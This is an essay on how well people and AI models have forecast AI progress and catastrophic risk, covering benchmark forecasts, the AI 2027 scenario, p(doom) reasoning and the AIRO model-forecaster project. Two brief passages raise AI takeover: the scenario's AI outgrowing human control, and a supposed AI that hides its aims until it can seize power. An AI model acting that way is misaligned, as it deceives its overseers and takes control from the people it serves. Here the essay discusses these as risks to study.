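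Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but this is one of the few cases where people forecast dangers instead of abilities.

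People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate at forecasting benchmark scores than those who expected it later. People can expect similar scores and disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not show whether he or Eli Lifland is right about when it will arrive.

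### Todd's review, and his stake in it

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and AI experts somewhat closer. The table gives some of his examples.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
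| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

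Todd's own forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was even further off.

Todd has a stake in the result, because a finding that AI beat expectations makes his March 2025 article look better. In it he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He has also been a member of LEAP, the institute's expert panel, since August 2025, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. He does report his own failures. For two of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell outside the range he had given because AI progressed faster than he expected. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the one in the last row by the end of 2027.

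He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a tiny step when, on a typical curve, it takes as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Some predictions of slower change were right. Most forecasters, including Todd, thought AI would not have had much effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't.

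Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one a few months later. He thinks forecasting methods that work well in other fields fail for AI, though some experts he spoke to don't agree that there is a problem.

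These misses share a cause, so they are not independent evidence. The same acceleration improved AI's mathematics and programming and helped companies sell more of it, so anyone who failed to foresee it would have been too low on every row of the table. Forecasters clearly underestimated 2025 and 2026, but their record is weaker evidence that they will underestimate the next two years.

### A year's progress in three weeks

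LEAP's forecast of METR's time horizons went out of date while the survey was still open. Panelists predicted the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

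The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, three days before its survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's median forecast and accounted for at least 80% of the increase that experts and superforecasters had expected over eight months.

The experts' median is close to what METR's original doubling time of seven months would give:

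1.5 hours × 2^(8.4 / 7) ≈ 3.4 hours

The same calculation gives 7.9 hours with the 3.5-month doubling time of recent models. The panelists may not have reasoned this way, but their answers match the older, slower trend. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he considered himself on track.

### Predictions that came too early

Public predictions have often erred in the other direction, overestimating how fast AI would advance. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series of reviews, rates the first claim mostly false and the second false in the sense that matters.

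By August 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger, a small public scorecard, had settled five of its 12 predictions and counted four as misses: both of the predictions above, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The only success was the Olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had thought unlikely.

This does not contradict Todd, because these lists are not random samples. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and the yearly review notes that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Surveys that ask everyone the same question avoid this problem.

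Counting hits and misses also doesn't show how many months or years too early a prediction was. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast got a Brier score of 0.36. AI solved one about nine months after his deadline, so he was much closer to the right date than the researchers who didn't expect one to be solved until 2054.

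Todd found the same pattern among company leaders. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. But some predictions were much further off. One commentator claimed in 2025 that an improved version of the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how fast real events were moving compared with the scenario in *AI 2027*, because the scenario is a story and has no probabilities to score. At a pace of 75%, something that happens 24 months into the story would take 32 months in real life.

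In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the forecast pace. In August, with more data, it raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At that pace, progress forecast to take 24 months would take 27 to 34.

The average covers very different results:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
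| OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company's annualized revenue would be $38 billion in September 2026 | Around $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| The leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| China would bring its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026 | They still compete independently |

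The group said its forecast of public attention to AI was its biggest error. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no rise, but the group thinks AI is much more prominent than a year ago and wonders whether it should have picked a different measure. It also doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are as secure against criminals and insiders as the leading company in the story.

How accurate a forecast looks sometimes depends on which version counts as the original prediction. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace that the scenario's timeline model implied, but at only 66% of the pace in the mistaken graph that the authors had shared publicly.

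The forecasters are grading their own work, though they publish the individual results. A pace below 100% doesn't mean that they expected progress too early overall, because the story was based on the year they considered most likely, and their median forecasts were later. The bigger limitation is that they have so far graded only the less controversial beginning of the story. The most disputed part, in which AI takes over AI research and then outgrows human control, begins in 2027.

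### An essay from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the story *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He reviewed it with the editor Clara Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He expected chatbots first, then models that reasoned by writing notes to themselves, and then groups of AI agents that checked each other's work, all of which arrived. He also wrote that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026 and that AI would not yet have raised GDP. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, but the actual number is in the billions.

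But he also expected a flood of AI propaganda, and an internet so divided that political and religious groups would use separate technology. Neither happened on anything like the scale he described. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He expected companies to create agents by training language models on games such as *Diplomacy*, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research.

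According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, the technical forecasts in both of Kokotajlo's scenarios held up, while those about politics and culture mostly did not. There are exceptions. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts about the chip supply and games were wrong, and he correctly predicted that the United States would restrict chip sales to China, although he expected this in 2024 and it happened in 2022. The pattern still seems real to me. He could extend a trend in computing power, but he had no similar trend for how political parties would use AI.

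The essay is impressive, though people still discuss it partly because it turned out well. Kokotajlo says he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. To judge how reliable such stories are, one would also need to find the ones from 2021 that readers have forgotten.

### What a good record says about doom

Someone who correctly predicted AI's progress deserves some trust on when AGI will arrive. But whether AGI would cause a catastrophe depends on what such systems would try to do, whether people could control them and how governments would react. Nardo argues that politics and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and forecasters have been least accurate on these subjects.

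Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress should still raise their p(doom), but perhaps not by much. Leo, a hypothetical sceptic, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, so his p(doom) is 0.2%. After seeing the progress of the past two years, he raises the chance of AGI to 80%, which quadruples his p(doom) to 0.8%. Someone who agrees with his new timeline but sees a 25% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives would have a p(doom) of 20%, and the record of benchmark forecasts doesn't show which of them is right.

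The passage of time doesn't help much either. Imagine that Jonas gives a 1% chance of human extinction within a decade and Kira gives 10%. If people are still here ten years later, Jonas had given that outcome a 99% chance and Kira a 90% chance. The evidence favours Jonas by:

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 to 1

A reader who had considered both forecasters equally likely to be right would now be 52% confident that Jonas was right. If both repeated the same forecasts every decade, humanity would have to survive 32 decades before the evidence favoured Jonas by 20 to 1.

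Brier scores show the same thing. Jonas would score 0.0001 and Kira 0.01, a difference of about 0.01. Superforecasters and experts differed by 0.12 on the Mathematical Olympiad question, twelve times as much. In any average that included both questions, the Olympiad question would therefore matter far more than the one about human survival.

### Forecasting smaller disasters

Researchers can learn more by forecasting events that are less extreme and more likely to happen soon. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Harford saw some promise in the project, which uses AI models as forecasters. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO takes the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6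 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

Every week each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO publishes each model's answers and their median. These were the medians on September 10, 2026, for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population:

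| Period | Caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

LEAP's experts had given lower figures, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, on a similar question about AI. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check. The models estimate the total damage from cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics and incidents involving misaligned AI. Each severity level is defined by a number of deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. As the deadlines pass, the institute can see which models were right.

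AI models have become good forecasters in general. One matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots in a Metaculus contest that summer, but by a margin too small to be meaningful.

AIRO asks AI forecasters much harder questions, about the distant future and about AI itself. Even the best of them have underestimated AI's progress, just as people have. AIRO also asks conditional questions, such as how the risk changes if AI improves faster than expected. According to Alexander, AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year before AIRO's launch. They have probably improved since, but in November he was still waiting for a proper measurement.

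LEAP's question about a smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, may also be answered fairly soon. Experts put the chance of such a disaster at 62% and superforecasters at 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming it happens, both groups gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 31–35% by 2035 and 16–18% by 2031. These chances are high enough that either result would give some evidence of how accurate the forecasters are.

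### Do small disasters say anything about extinction?

Geologists can estimate how often large earthquakes will strike a region by counting small ones, because the same process causes both. Harford suggests that smaller losses from AI "might well tell us something about larger risks", which would be true if the smaller and larger losses had similar causes.

A smaller AI disaster, or the absence of one, may often be weak evidence about the risk of AI doom. LEAP's panelists most commonly expected a smaller disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. If a faulty program shut down a power grid and 60 people died, we would learn that companies trusted unreliable software, but little about whether a much more capable AI would try to take power from people. An AI that would try might also cause no trouble until it was strong enough to succeed,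 so a decade without disasters would not rule out that danger.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels, such as matching teams of experts on a test of solving virology problems. Most participants didn't expect AI to match those teams until after 2030, but it had probably done so by April 2025.

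The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 3% at a rate of 0.3% a year and 14% at 1.5%. An epidemic in that time would favour the higher estimate by almost 5 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than Jonas and Kira could get from ten years of survival. Ten years without one would favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1. Smaller disasters therefore provide strong evidence mainly when they happen and do harm.

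Researchers can look in advance for the events that would be most informative about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions. They used simplified networks of linked events to find questions whose answers would change people's estimates of that risk.

A disaster can also change the risk itself if it prompts governments to act, though LEAP's panelists disagreed about whether it would. After the same accident, one person could therefore reasonably raise their p(doom) because AI has proved more dangerous than expected, while another could reasonably lower theirs because people may now act to reduce the danger.
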